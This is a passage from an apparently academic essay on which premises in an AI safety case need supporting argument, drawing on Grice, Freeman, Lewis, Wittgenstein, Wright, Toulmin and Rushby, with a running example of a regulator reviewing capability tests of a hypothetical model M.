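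Kaas and Habli's running example is an AI system that predicts when a patient in intensive care can come off a ventilator. A clinician asks which patient features the system uses, and the developer answers that it mainly uses the ones clinicians would expect, such as the level of sedation and the mode of ventilation. Kaas and Habli think this is about enough, and a longer answer would risk becoming irrelevant. A regulator asks, more pointedly, why ethnicity, gender and age are among the inputs. The developer replies that they have almost no influence on the predictions and, when pressed, admits that nobody has trained a version without them.

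The maxim of quantity fairly directly implies a rule for safety cases, which is that an author should support a premise until more support would make no difference to what the intended reader ought to decide. Suppose M's safety case has thirty pages on how the graders scored the novices (P4) and two lines on P5. If the regulator already has good reason to trust the scoring, it doesn't need most of the thirty pages. It does need much more than two lines on P5, because its decision depends on P5 and it can't supply the missing argument itself. A reader who distrusts the graders might need all thirty pages on P4.

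The maxim also applies to what an author leaves out. Grice was interested in what listeners infer when they assume a speaker is being cooperative. A regulator who assumes this will think that a premise stated without argument needs none. If the developer knows of new tools that might get more out of M and doesn't mention them, it has misled the regulator without writing a false sentence. In a conversation the regulator could ask a follow-up question, but a written safety case has to answer the likely questions in advance, so it needs to be longer than any of Kaas and Habli's exchanges.

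Their measure of success fits a review less well. They count an exchange as good when it efficiently persuades the listener of a safety claim, which they assume is true and justified. A regulator can't assume this, because the purpose of the review is to find out whether it is. The regulator needs to hear the reasons against the claim too, even though they slow persuasion.

### When both sides agree on something false

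The developer and the regulator may agree on a premise and both be wrong. Suppose they took P2 from the same few specialists, none of whom has worked on attacks that begin with a phone call to a help desk. Such attacks will continue, but P2 still counts as a reputable opinion, is in both commitment stores and the common ground, and holds in Carneades because the regulator has accepted it.

Agreement on a premise is only meant to settle who has to argue, not whether the premise is true, so it doesn't help a board that has to act on the conclusion. It helps more to make the important premises ordinary premises, which the developer must argue for even if the regulator stays silent. This protects against careless silence, but not against both parties being persuaded by the same bad argument.

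Aristotle himself tested reputable opinions. *The Endoxon Mystique* (Frede, 2012) discusses a passage of the *Ethics* in which he first sets out how things appear to people and works through the difficulties. He then tries to prove all the reputable opinions on the subject or, failing that, most of them and the most authoritative. On this approach, the reviewer would include P2 at the start of the review because of the specialists' opinion, then look for difficulties, for instance by checking last year's known break-ins against the list.

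The philosopher James Freeman goes further and rejects agreement as the test. In *Premise Acceptability, Deontology, Internalism, Justification* (1995), he distinguishes two meanings of "acceptable": that some audience would accept a claim, and that it is proper to accept it. He is interested only in the second. In his view, a premise is acceptable when there is a *presumption* in its favour from the challenger's point of view. This means that the challenger is obliged to concede it, because the arguer has answered her objections and further evidence would serve no purpose. Conceding out of politeness or for lack of time doesn't create a presumption.

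Whether a premise is presumed acceptable depends on its source. In *Consider the source* (1996), Freeman counts both a person's own faculties, such as perception and memory, and the testimony of others as sources. Borrowing from the philosopher Alvin Plantinga, he lists four conditions for trusting a source: it works properly, operates in a suitable environment, aims at truth, and is reliable. The challenger can accept a premise without proving that these conditions are met, as long as she has adequate grounds for it and no strong reason to think that something has gone wrong.

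This separates P4 from P5 quite well. P4 rests on the testimony of people who watched the tests and scored them, and a regulator with no reason to doubt them should probably concede it. P5 is a forecast about strangers using tools that may not exist yet. It is hard to name a source with a good record on such questions, so there may be no presumption for P5 even if everyone involved believes it. *On Presumptions, Burdens of Proof, and Explanations* (Bodlović, 2020) describes the standard view that a presumption needs no support until the opponent gives sufficient reasons against it. Granting P5 a presumption would therefore put the reviewer in the same position as treating the danger as an exception in Carneades would.

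In his book *Acceptable Premises* (2005), Freeman adds a condition from D. S. Clark: if mistakenly accepting a premise would cost more than getting further evidence, the existing evidence is not enough. Suppose a false P5 would lead to £20 million of damage, and another month of testing with newer tools would cost £200,000. By this condition, the developer should do the testing. Read literally, though, the condition ignores how likely the mistake is. When the possible damage is very large, nearly every premise would need more evidence, and so would the premises behind that evidence. A more usable rule multiplies the damage by the probability of error and compares the result with the cost of testing. If that probability is 0.1%, the expected damage is £20,000 and the developer can stop, but at 5% it is £1 million and the developer should keep testing. Someone has to defend the probability,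 since the decision depends on it.

Freeman acknowledges that his account doesn't guarantee true premises either. He discusses an example from the philosopher Edmund Gettier, in which a company president tells Smith that another applicant, Jones, will get the job. Smith has no reason to doubt the president, so there is a presumption in favour of what he said, but it is false. A regulator with an honest but mistaken test report is in the same position. The less the regulator knows, the fewer objections it will have, and the more easily it will accept a false premise.

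Other critics doubt that the approach reaches the premises people disagree about. Mark Weinstein, in his review of *Acceptable Premises*, points out that Freeman's examples are mostly uncontroversial, and asks how far each source extends. We can see a tree, but can we see that it is healthy, or that its condition indicates damage to the environment? A tester can likewise see M fail a task, but the claims that M cannot do the task and that nobody will ever get it to depend on theories about how models work. *A Critical-Rationalist Approach To Premise Acceptability* (2010) objects that asking where information comes from tends to overlook the audience. This is a fair point about persuasion, since a regulator that distrusts the company's testers won't be persuaded by their good record until it can check that record. For a safety case, though, overlooking where information comes from seems worse,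 because an audience that is easy to convince can approve a dangerous model.

### People who are not in the room

The hospitals and small businesses that a novice might attack with M's help took no part in the review, so they have not agreed to any of the premises. Their absence matters most for P6. In the earlier illustration, a gain of 7 points meant about 700 more successful attacks, and the two organisations that agreed this was acceptable will suffer few of them.

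In Carneades, a premise becomes questioned only if someone with the right to question it does so. Carneades does not specify who has that right, because Gordon and colleagues deliberately left out rules for who may take part and when, so that others could add them for each setting.

The regulator represents the public up to a point, but its staff may have the same training as the developer's and overlook the same problems. Perelman and Olbrechts-Tyteca's universal audience suggests a different remedy, in which the author asks whether every reasonable person, including a hospital administrator, would accept the premise. This exercise is useful for P2 to P5, although an administrator the author imagines is easier to satisfy than a real one.

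Kaas and Habli want patients to hear about safety. In one of their exchanges, a patient asks how anyone can be sure that the system will be right, and the clinician answers that the system only assists and that its predictions match clinical judgement. The patient gets a lay explanation but, in this exchange, has no way to change the safety case.

A regulator could give outsiders that power by publishing the safety case and letting anybody question it. Carneades allows this, because any number of people can act as proponent or opponent. But merely questioning an unsupported assumption defeats it, so a competitor could stall a release by questioning every assumption in the document. Gordon and colleagues describe one theory in which asking a critical question is enough to shift the burden back to the arguer, and another in which the questioner must first offer some evidence. Requiring evidence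 would discourage the competitor, but it would also shut out the hospital, which can't test M because it has no access to it.

A low standard of evidence might deal with both problems. If one credible report is enough to reopen P2, a hospital's IT manager could reopen it by describing how an attacker talked the help desk into resetting a password, something the manager may well know more about than the developer does. The developer, which has better access to everything else, would then have to show that the list still covers the attacks that matter. This works less well for P6, because an administrator who thinks 700 more attacks are too many may have no new evidence to report.

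## Premises that may stand without argument

Every safety case leaves some premise unargued, even though agreement can't make it safe to do so. M's developer, for instance, doesn't argue that its test logs are genuine, and readers wouldn't expect a long argument that they are. But if somebody forged the logs, P4 has no evidence behind it. Most people would probably say that the developer should argue for P3 (that the tests show the most M can do) but needn't argue that nobody forged the logs. This difference is hard to explain without appealing to what the two parties happen to accept.

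### The car buyer and the safety engineer

One explanation is that the doubts a person has to rule out depend on who is speaking and why. *Detangling Safety Knowledge with Contextualism* (Chen, 2025), a memorandum Mary Chen wrote as a NASA intern, applies this idea to safety through a story about a car.

John reads expert reviews, takes test drives, looks up crash statistics and buys a clunky-looking car with a good reputation. He says he knows it is safe, and his friends agree. Jeanine, a safety engineer who designed an important part of the car's safety system, says John doesn't know the car is safe, because he doesn't understand how the system works. She says she doesn't know either, because she designed only one part and can't say how it fits with the rest.

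John and Jeanine seem to contradict each other, but Chen argues that both can be right because the meaning of "knows" depends partly on the speaker's context. Philosophers call this view *epistemic contextualism*. Other words also depend on context. Someone who says "all the mugs are in the dishwasher" means all the mugs in the house, and a highway can be flat for a road although a dining table is flatter. On this view, to know something, a person has to rule out the *relevant alternatives*, the ways it could be false that matter in the context. John has ruled out failed crash tests and bad accident statistics. Jeanine has more to rule out because her job is to think about much less likely malfunctions.

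The speaker's context sets the standard for knowledge. If the context of the person spoken about set it instead, John, the buyer, would know that the car is safe by his easy standard, while Jeanine, its engineer, would not know it by her hard one.

Similarly, M's sales director could truthfully say "we know the tests were thorough" while the head of testing truthfully said "we don't". The regulator is then unsure whose standard to use. Chen suggests that Jeanine is also claiming that her standard is better. People tend to agree when lives are at stake, although the extra certainty can cost more than the reduction in risk is worth.

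Regulation can settle in advance which possible failures a company must rule out, so that the regulator and the company agree on what it means to "know" a premise. A rule about P3 might require testers to fine-tune the model and to try every hacking tool on a published list. Buyers benefit too, because John can't inspect the brakes but can know that the car passed tests designed by experts. Chen warns that buyers will be falsely confident if the regulations are less thorough than they imagine.

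### Which alternatives may be ignored

The philosopher David Lewis tried to write rules for what counts as relevant. According to *Elusive knowledge* (Lewis, 1996), a person knows something if her evidence eliminates every possibility in which it is false, except those that "we are properly ignoring", where "we" are the people discussing what she knows.

| Rule | What it requires or allows | Example from M's safety case |
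|---|---|---|
| Actuality | Nobody may ignore what is in fact the case | If the logs are forgeries, nobody learned P4 from them |
| Belief | Nobody may ignore a possibility that the person believes, or ought to believe, strongly enough; higher stakes lower the threshold | Even a modest chance that the testers missed something counts |
| Resemblance | Nobody may ignore a possibility that is strikingly like one the other rules protect | M may be like other models that testers underestimated |
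| Reliability | People may assume that perception, memory and testimony are working | The reviewer may take the testers' word for what they saw |
| Method | People may assume that a sample is representative and that the best explanation is true | The reviewer may treat the novices in the tests as typical |
| Conservatism | People may ignore what everyone around them ignores, if everyone knows this | Reviewers normally ignore forgery |
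| Attention | A possibility that people are thinking about is one they are not ignoring | Somebody mentions forgery |

The permissions for reliability, method and conservatism give way easily when there is a reason for doubt.

P3 does badly under the Rule of Resemblance. Lewis discusses a traveller in a district full of fake barns who happens to look at one of the few real ones. The traveller correctly believes that it is a barn, but he doesn't know it, because he could easily have been looking at a fake. If testers have often underestimated other models, M's developer is in the same position, even if these tests found everything. The premise about the logs does better. The reviewer may rely on the testers' records, as people rely on most testimony, unless forgery is common in the industry or the timestamps look odd.

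A reviewer can't just use the table as a checklist, though. The Rule of Actuality lets her ignore forgery only if nobody forged the logs, and she has no way to check that separately. Lewis accepts that people may be unable to tell whether they are ignoring a possibility properly. His rules describe what the developer needs in order to know P4, but a regulator needs more than that to check it.

### Unsettling a premise by mentioning a doubt

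Suppose the reviewer now asks, "What if somebody forged the logs?" Everybody is now thinking about forgery, so it becomes relevant by the Rule of Attention. The developer's evidence doesn't eliminate it, because good forgeries would look exactly like the real logs, so the developer no longer knows P4. The reviewer did this without producing any evidence, and she could do the same to nearly any premise in the document.

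Lewis accepts consequences of this kind. He writes of a person who thinks up far-fetched doubts, "He would have known more, had he been less imaginative." This would be a perverse rule for reviews, since a developer could improve its safety case by choosing less imaginative reviewers.

Lewis considers several ways to escape a possibility once someone has raised it. If a guest suggests suspecting the butler, and then learns that it was the previous butler who had the criminal record, everyone will want to drop the subject and will soon manage to. A harder case is a defence lawyer who raises a far-fetched possibility that the jurors would prefer to ignore. They can try, but Lewis thinks there may be no definite answer to whether they know in the meantime that the defendant is guilty. He points out that the jurors don't need one to decide what to believe, how strongly to believe it, and whether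 to convict.

That seems to be his best reply, and it also applies to a board. Mentioning forgery doesn't make forgery more likely, so if the board was right to be 99% confident in P4 before the question, it should be just as confident afterwards, unless the question reminds people of evidence they had overlooked. But on this reply, the decision no longer depends on whether the board "knows" P4, so the theory of when people may say "know" no longer settles which premises need an argument.

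Lewis also describes knowledge that holds up better when someone raises a possibility that had been ignored. Someone who looks round a study without seeing the cat may know that the cat isn't there. Someone who has also opened the desk drawers knows it better, because her knowledge depends more on possibilities she has eliminated and less on possibilities she ignores. The developer could likewise give an outside firm a copy of the logs every night, and would then have an answer if somebody mentioned later tampering.

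Another possible escape is to divide attention. Lewis imagines two philosophers on a walk who discuss far-fetched doubts and still know the way, because the part of each mind that navigates ignores those doubts. A company could similarly divide attention between departments, with the security team considering forgery while the graders ignore it. *Compartmentalized Knowledge* argues that dividing the mind conflicts with Lewis's central claim that attention to possible error destroys knowledge. Whoever is right about minds, the board must combine the departments' findings before it decides, and it can't then ignore what the security team told it.

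Chen doesn't discuss the Rule of Attention, but her account of regulation suggests a more practical reply. If a regulation specifies which alternatives the developer must rule out, a reviewer doesn't change the standard by mentioning another. The reviewer is proposing a stricter standard and, like Jeanine, must argue that it is better. This would stop reviewers from holding up a release by inventing doubts.

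A shared standard works only if it stays fixed while people argue. Chen cites the philosopher Jonathan Ichikawa's view that people in a conversation face pressure to converge on one standard, and a persistent reviewer could use that pressure to raise it. But if the published list of hacking tools leaves out the one M would perform best with, the developer and the regulator can fully meet their standard and still be wrong about P3. Somebody must therefore be able to add to the list, and it seems reasonable to ask that person to do more than name a missing tool.

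### Standing until somebody gives a reason

Under the *default and challenge* view, which philosophers usually connect with Michael Williams and Robert Brandom, an author has to defend a premise only when somebody gives a reason to doubt it. The reviewer therefore has to do more than in Carneades, where a bare question is enough to make an assumption need support.

*On Epistemic Entitlement (II)* (Wright, 2014) deals with a closely related dispute. A visitor to a zoo sees striped animals and concludes that they are zebras. His evidence would be worthless if they were disguised mules. On what Wright calls the liberal view, the visitor needs only to have no reason to suspect a disguise. On the conservative view, he needs independent grounds to rule it out before what he sees can count as evidence. The philosopher James Pryor takes the liberal view of perception. *Reflections on Moore's 'Proof'*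 calls his position a "negative entitlement" because it requires no prior support for the background condition.

Wright says that liberalism about every condition would permit a great deal of irresponsible belief, while conservatism about every condition would set impossibly high standards. Anyone who accepts premises by default therefore still has to specify which ones.

The best argument for liberalism comes from children, who learn what is in front of them by looking and have never considered trick lighting. A developer that publishes a safety case is hardly in a child's position. Wright distinguishes having good grounds for a belief from claiming to have them. If a man at a window says that a blue jay has landed on the bird feeder, a friend may ask whether he can tell a blue jay from a robin. To keep his claim, the man has to say "of course" and be able to dismiss the doubt rationally.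 He can't reply that he has no view and doesn't need one.

A safety case is a public claim of this sort. The developer may leave forgery out of the document, but must take a position on it if the regulator asks, even if there is no evidence of forgery. A short account of who had access to the logs might be enough.

Default and challenge also works badly when one side holds most of the evidence. The reasons to doubt P3 are likely to be in the developer's own files, which might include a chart showing M's scores still rising when the tests ended, or a tester's note that there was no time to try a promising tool. A reviewer who sees only the finished test report will have no reason to challenge P3, so the board can infer very little from her silence.

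Suppose the testers miss something important in 20 of every 100 reviews, and the reviewer never raises a false alarm. With full access to the files, she finds a reason for doubt in 16 of those 20 reviews. She says nothing in the other 4 or in the 80 where the testers missed nothing important, so when she is silent, the chance that they missed something is 4 in 84, or about 5%. With only the finished report, she finds a reason for doubt in just 1 of the 20, so the chance when she is silent is 19 in 99, or about 19%, close to the 20% the board started with.

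P3 shouldn't stand by default unless the reviewer has had a real chance to find something wrong with it. Even full access may not be enough, because testers can miss an ability and leave no trace of it in the files, and then nobody can give a reason to doubt P3.

Forgery also happens where the regulator can't see it, but somebody has to do it, and colleagues may notice. Their silence is fairly good evidence that the logs are genuine only if they can report forgery to the regulator without losing their jobs. The default for the logs is therefore easier to defend than the default for P3, but it depends on staff having that protection.

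### Wittgenstein's hinges

Neither approach explains why some premises seem exempt from doubt. Ludwig Wittgenstein took up that question in *On Certainty*, responding to G. E. Moore, who had listed ordinary propositions that he claimed to know with certainty. Wittgenstein agreed that such propositions are certain but denied that we know them, because we never established them by investigation. We rely on them when we investigate other things. If we want a door to turn, he wrote, "the hinges must stay put". He gave an example similar to the case of the logs, in which historians check the story of Napoleon but don't check whether every report about him is based on forgery.

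*Hinge Propositions and the Serenity Prayer* (Wright, 2004) sorts the examples into groups. Some hinges work as rules for handling evidence. If a person counts 13 satsumas and 7 bananas in a bowl, and then counts 21 pieces of fruit, she concludes that she miscounted and does not doubt arithmetic. Other hinges, such as what her own name is, have so much evidence behind them that doubting them would make her doubt nearly everything else. The existence of the earth belongs to a third group, because it is hard to say what could count as evidence against it. People have to accept it before anything they see can be evidence about the world around them.

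Hinges can change. Wittgenstein compares them to a river bed that washes away in some places and hardens in others, so a proposition people once tested can become one they use to test others.

P3 is clearly not a hinge. If it is false, one company has misjudged one model, and nobody else has to revise their beliefs. "Records are not all forgeries" looks much more like a hinge, since an auditor who doubted it could not rely on any records. But the developer needs the narrower premise that nobody forged these particular logs. Wright distinguishes hinges from local presuppositions like this, such as "my eyes are working properly now". Giving up a local presupposition would not force us to abandon most of our other beliefs, but he argues that we may still sometimes take one on trust.

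### Wright's conditions for entitlement

His fullest account of when we may do so is his half of *On Epistemic Entitlement* (Wright and Davies, 2004), a pair of papers. A *presupposition* of an inquiry is a proposition that nobody could doubt in advance without also doubting that the inquiry is competent or that its result means anything. Someone is *entitled* to a presupposition, without evidence for it, when two conditions hold:

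1. There is no sufficient reason to believe that it is false.
2. Any attempt to justify it would rest on further presuppositions that are no more secure, and so on without end.

Wright gives the example of counting the books on a shelf and getting 26. The count presupposes that his eyes and memory were working and that no book vanished while he counted. He could have his eyesight checked, but he would then have to trust his eyes to read the optician's report. If responsible inquiry required him to check every presupposition, he would never finish counting, so it can't require that. Instead, he accepts the risk of being wrong, as a cyclist accepts the risk that the steering will fail. One answer to the regress of reasons is therefore that an argument may stop where going further would not reach a firmer premise.

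P3 is a presupposition of M's safety case, because anybody who doubts it must also doubt that a low score means much. It may fail the first condition, if other models have surprised their testers. It certainly seems to fail the second. Wright considers a gambler who predicts the winners of horse races by rolling dice for each runner. The gambler presupposes that the method works, but he isn't entitled to, because he could easily test it against the results, and reading the results is much more reliable than rolling dice. P3 can also be tested, because a second team can spend a month on M with different tools, and a single higher score would refute it.

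The condition is that each check must rest on something firmer than the premise it checks. The second team's result depends on matters such as whether the graders scored the attempts correctly, which is much safer to assume than a claim about the limits of what M can do. The developer might object that the second team could miss something too, and a third team after that, so the checking would never end. But the condition does not require testing to prove P3, which no amount of testing could do.

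The premise about the logs may stand without argument. Suppose nobody has seen any sign of tampering, so the first condition holds. The reviewer could compare the logs with the servers' own records, but anyone able to forge the logs could perhaps have altered those too. She could ask the administrator, who might be the forger. More checks like these don't necessarily help, because they may all fail for the same reason. Chen gives the example of an aircraft with three computers that back each other up. Say each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing. If the failures are independent, all three fail together one time in a billion. If a bug in their shared operating system causes the failures, all three fail together one time in 1,000. Three copies of the logs have a similar weakness if one administrator controls them all.

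Some checks do give the reviewer firmer evidence. If the outside firm received a checksum of the logs each night during the tests, she can compare it with the present file in a few minutes to see whether anybody has changed the file since. The developer isn't entitled to assume that the file is unchanged, because it can easily show this. The checksum doesn't show that the entries were true when the testers wrote them. To check that, the reviewer could watch some of the tests being repeated, but eventually she would be checking whether the staff had staged the repeat for her benefit. At about that point Wright's second condition starts to hold, and she may trust whatever remains unchecked. How much remains depends on which checks are available, so a developer could lose an entitlement just because somebody had invented a better way to keep records.

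According to Wright, an entitlement is also an entitlement to trust a premise, which excludes doubt, and not just permission to stipulate it. A person who is unsure whether his eyes are working can't rationally believe, from seeing snow, that it is snowing. He can only work out what he would believe if his eyes were working. A developer with private doubts about its logs is in the same position. It can write "we assume that the logs are genuine" and show what would follow, but it shouldn't tell the board that M's help stayed below the margin.

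### Reasonable trust and the chance of error

The main objection to using entitlement in a safety case is that it doesn't make a premise any more likely to be true. Wright himself says that being entitled to accept a proposition "has no direct connection with the likelihood of its truth". The reviewer is entitled to trust the logs because she has no reason to suspect them and can't review anything without trusting something, but neither fact would stop someone from forging them.

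Pedersen (2009), in *Entitlement, value and rationality*, asks whether an entitlement of this kind is a reason for belief or a more practical kind of reason. One reply he examines is that trust is a *dominant strategy*, a choice that turns out at least as well as the alternatives whatever the facts are. In Wright's example of such a choice, Robinson Crusoe is starving and can find only strange fruit on his island. If the fruit is edible, eating it saves him, and if it is poisonous, he is no worse off than if he had starved.

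Unlike Crusoe, M's board can wait. If the logs are forgeries, releasing M could be far worse than delaying it for a month. Wright makes a similar comparison in his own account. He requires that the inquiry be indispensable, or valuable enough to justify the trust, for instance because its failure would leave us no worse off than never attempting it. A review that uses the logs can probably meet that requirement as long as nobody acts on the result. Once the board uses the result to decide whether M goes on sale, a mistaken review may be worse than no review, and the case for trusting the logs without further checks becomes much weaker.

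Another worry is that trust at the bottom of an argument spreads upwards, which Wright compares to rising damp. If the reviewer only trusts that the logs are genuine, it is hard to see how she can do more than trust P4, which rests on them. Wright replies that if the logs are genuine, they are good evidence and P4 is well supported. Only the further claim that the evidence is good remains at risk. This may satisfy a philosopher who wants to answer a sceptic, but it is little use to the board. If the logs turn out to be forged, both claims lose their support when M is already on sale.

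The board therefore needs an estimate of the chance of forgery even for a premise that the developer may leave unargued. Suppose the chance is 0.5%, and that releasing M based on forged logs would carry a 10% chance of catastrophe. The resulting risk is 0.05%, half of the 0.1% limit that Clymer and colleagues use as an example. Allowing the developer to trust the logs without argument doesn't reduce that risk. If nightly checksums and a few surprise visits cut the chance of forgery to 0.1%, the risk falls to 0.01%.

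## Disputes about the facts and disputes about the inference

A reviewer who accepts all the facts in the test logs can still dispute what the developer infers from them. She may agree that M raised the novices' success rate by 7 points but deny that this shows how much M could help an attacker. The two kinds of dispute are hard to separate because an author can turn almost any doubtful inference into a doubtful fact by stating the missing step as another premise. Some safety engineers think authors should always do this.

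### Doubting what we know and doubting how we reason

The distinction comes from John Rushby's *Logic and Epistemology in Safety Cases* (2013). Rushby, a computer scientist at the research institute SRI International, argues that a safety case is open to only two kinds of doubt. *Epistemic doubt* concerns our knowledge of the system and its surroundings, such as whether the engineers have found all the hazards. *Logic doubt* concerns our reasoning from that knowledge.

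Suppose M's developer concludes, from the average gain of 7 points, that M gives no meaningful help with any task on the list. This conclusion can be false even if every premise is true, because the average can be small when the gain on a single task is large. A reviewer can find this mistake in reasoning without knowing anything about hacking, but to challenge P2 (that the list covers the attacks that matter), she has to know how real break-ins happen.

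Rushby would like computers to deal with most of the logic doubt. Authors would write their claims in a formal language, and software would check that each claim follows from the ones below it. A reviewer could delete an assumption and see which steps of the proof fail. People would still have to judge the claims at the bottom. If one of these rests on a specialist's opinion, the author would enter it under a rule equivalent to "because an expert says so" and attach the expert's explanation as a comment. Rushby gives the example of a computer-checked proof of the existence of God. The reasoning is formally correct, so most readers will examine the premises closely.

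Experience in aviation suggests that the premises deserve most of the attention. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) write in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* that no modern aircraft has had an accident because engineers failed to check the system properly against its safety requirements. They trace the failures to the requirements themselves. For example, in the fatal Boeing 737 crashes involving the MCAS flight-control software, nobody had dealt with the hazard of a single faulty sensor. Aviation engineers can check software against requirements because they understand how it works. Nobody understands a trained model like M that well, so its safety case has fewer steps that logic can check and depends even more on its premises.

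### Rushby's threshold

Rushby (2015), in *On the Interpretation Of Assurance Case Arguments*, turned the distinction into a procedure for reading a safety case.

1. Separate the argument into two kinds of step. An *evidential step* goes from observations to a claim, and a *reasoning step* goes from claims to a further claim.
2. For each evidential step, weigh how strongly the evidence supports the claim.
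3. If the weight crosses a threshold, accept the claim as a "settled fact" and use it as a premise.
4. Read every reasoning step as a deduction, so that if the lower claims are all true, the higher claim must be true.
5. If the lower claims only suggest the higher one, find the missing assumption, add it as another claim, and support it in the same way.

The weighing in step 2 depends on how well the evidence distinguishes a true claim from a false one. One measure that Rushby discusses compares the probability of seeing evidence E if claim C is true with its probability if C is false:

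weight = [P(E if C) − P(E if not C)] ÷ [P(E if C) + P(E if not C)]

The result is close to 1 when the evidence would be very unlikely if the claim were false, and 0 when the evidence is equally likely either way. In Rushby's illustration, correct software passes a set of tests 98.5% of the time and incorrect software passes 33% of the time, which gives a weight of about 0.5. On his assumptions, a pass raises the probability that the software is correct from about 98.5% to 99.5%. If the testers first make sure that the specification is testable, incorrect software passes only 13% of the time and the weight rises to 0.76. Rushby says that he made these numbers up, and that in practice people can weigh evidence informally. Choosing the threshold is a separate problem.

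P4 (that M's help stayed below the margin in the tests) scores high on this measure. The report will almost certainly show a low score if P4 is true, and an honest report almost certainly won't if P4 is false. P3 (that the tests show the most M can do) scores lower. The developer's evidence was that M's scores stopped rising in the last two of six weeks. Suppose this would happen 90% of the time if the testers had found everything, and 60% of the time if they had missed something, since testers who run out of ideas also stop making progress. The weight is then (0.9 − 0.6) ÷ (0.9 + 0.6), or 0.2.

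The procedure doesn't allow a step that is only slightly weak. A less careful developer might have written only "M's help stayed below the margin in the tests, so M will give novices no meaningful help with real attacks". That evidence suggests the conclusion but doesn't imply it. To make the step valid, the developer has to add P2, P3 and P5 (that nobody will get more out of M after release), along with the definition in P1. Each open doubt then has its own premise, which the developer must support, stipulate or visibly leave unsupported.

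Rushby gives two reasons for insisting on deductive steps. First, safety cases are too large to take in at once, and a reviewer can check deductive steps one at a time. If a step has a gap, she has to search the rest of the document for something that fills it. Second, nobody can measure the gap. Some missing assumption would make the step valid. If the author knew anything about that assumption, leaving it out would be irresponsible, so the author must know nothing about it and can't estimate how doubtful it is.

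The second reason seems too strong. People can estimate how often a kind of inference fails without knowing what is missing from it. If low test scores had proved misleading for 5 of 20 earlier models, a reviewer would have a rough idea of the risk even if nobody could explain the five failures. Rushby could reply that the developer should then state the failure rate as a premise. That is probably right, but it means that authors sometimes know roughly how often an inference fails before they know which premise it lacks.

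Ruth put P3 in the main argument, while Imran followed Hawkins and moved it to a separate confidence argument. Rushby accepts that a separate argument makes the main one easier to read, but objects that nobody has explained how to work out what the confidence argument contributes, so authors can't tell when they have written enough. He would side with Ruth, because the main argument isn't valid without P3.

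### Toulmin's data, warrant and backing

In *The Uses of Argument* (1958), Toulmin thought it a mistake to call everything that supports a conclusion a premise. In his best-known example, someone claims that Harry is a British subject. A challenger asks, "What have you got to go on?", and is told that Harry was born in Bermuda. Toulmin calls this fact the *data*. The challenger may accept it and still ask, "How do you get there?" More facts about Harry won't help, because she can ask the same question about those. She needs a general rule that permits the step, such as "a man born in Bermuda will be a British subject". Toulmin calls the rule a *warrant*, and compares the difference between data and warrants to that between questions of fact and questions of law in court.

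If the challenger also questions the warrant, the arguer can defend it with *backing*, here the British Nationality Acts. *Introduction* (Hitchcock and Verheij, 2006) lists two more elements. A *qualifier* such as "presumably" shows how strongly the warrant supports the claim, and a *rebuttal* states when the warrant doesn't apply, for example if Harry has changed his nationality. Acceptable backing differs between fields, because a statute can back a rule about nationality but not one about steel.

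Toulmin also separates *warrant-using* arguments from *warrant-establishing* ones. In a warrant-using argument, everyone already accepts the rule, so the author only has to supply the data. In a warrant-establishing argument, the rule is new, so the author has to show that it works, typically by testing it on cases where people can check the answer independently.

An engineer who checks a bridge beam uses a warrant. Suppose the beam spans 10 metres, rests on a support at each end, and carries 20 kilonewtons per metre, including its own weight. The standard formula gives the greatest bending moment, the turning effect that the beam has to resist:

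20 × 10² ÷ 8 = 250 kilonewton-metres

The engineer divides this by a figure for the beam's cross-section, say 0.002 cubic metres, and gets a stress of 125 newtons per square millimetre. The steel can take 275 before it bends permanently. A reviewer might ask whether lorries will be heavier than the engineer assumed, or whether the supplier delivered the right steel, but she won't ask the engineer to prove the formula.

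M's developer has to take a step of the same shape, from the measured 7 points to a claim about M's real ability.

| Toulmin's term | Bridge | M |
|---|---|---|
| Data | The span, the load and the cross-section | M's help in the tests was 7 points |
| Claim | The stress is 125 newtons per square millimetre | M could not have added more than 7 points |
| Warrant | The beam formula | Six weeks of competent testing brings out the most a model can do |
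| Backing | Mechanics, and a long record of tests on beams | A few earlier models, at best |
| Rebuttal | Unless the beam buckles sideways | Unless the testers lacked a tool or an idea |

The developer may present this as a warrant-using argument, with a table of scores followed by a conclusion. But reviewers don't already accept the rule, so the developer has to establish it. It could take twelve older models, have a team test each for six weeks without seeing anyone else's results, and compare the team's scores with the best anyone has achieved using the tools of the time. If the team matched the best result for nine of the twelve, the warrant would need the qualifier "usually", which would make it much weaker than the beam formula.

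Klumpp (2005), in *Warranting Arguments, the Virtue of Verb*, describes how warrants gain authority when they lead to wise decisions and lose it when they lead to bad ones. People have had a very long time to judge the beam formula by its results, but only a few years to judge rules about testing AI models, and the models keep changing.

A reviewer can also demand too much. Toulmin points out that somebody who rejects every warrant for reasoning from the past to the future cannot make rational predictions. If M's reviewer refuses to learn anything about M from earlier models, no argument for P5 could satisfy her.

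It isn't always clear which sentence in a document is the warrant. Toulmin notes that the same sentence can report a fact in one setting and authorise an inference in another. *Toulmin's Problematic Notion of Warrant* argues against applying his categories to written arguments at all. In *Toulmin's Warrants*, Hitchcock (2002) applied them to 50 arguments taken at random from books in a university library, and had no difficulty telling the grounds from the warrant in 49. This is encouraging for reviewers, although an expert on Toulmin probably finds the distinction easier to draw than most people do.

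### Side-claims and reusable theories

Bloomfield and Rushby's stricter method for writing safety cases combines the deductive reading with something much like Toulmin's warrants. Bloomfield and Rushby (2020), in *Assurance 2.0*, say that an author should make each reasoning step deductive if possible, and often need a *side-claim* to do it. A side-claim states the condition under which the other claims are enough. If an author argues that a system is safe by going through its hazards one at a time, the side-claim is that the list of hazards is complete. In logical terms it is one more premise:

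side-claim and other claims together → conclusion

The separate name still helps because it shows the reviewer which claim the step depends on. In M's safety case, P2 is the side-claim for using a list to cover attacks, and P3 is the side-claim for inferring M's ability from its scores.

*Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2022) also separates a *measured claim*, which describes what the evidence is, from a *useful claim*, which describes what it means. P4 is a measured claim, and "M can't give novices meaningful help" is a useful one. The author of a safety case usually gets from one to the other by citing a *theory*, the paper's term for a self-contained account of why a method works and what it can show. Specialists write and review the theory once, outside any particular safety case, and other authors then cite it.

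They explain the idea with a teenager, Jon, who wants his friend Tim to drive him to a game. Jon's father might ask whether Tim has met the legal requirements, has avoided accidents, has a reputation for driving safely, and has nothing going on in his life that would make him drive worse than usual. It is up to people who study young drivers to decide whether those are the right questions. If they have already written a good theory, Jon's father only has to check the facts about Tim and make sure the theory applies to him.

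A theory can therefore settle a warrant for one document because another document has argued for it. This differs from assuming the warrant, because the reviewer can look up the argument, and the author still has to show that the theory is credible and that the system meets its conditions.

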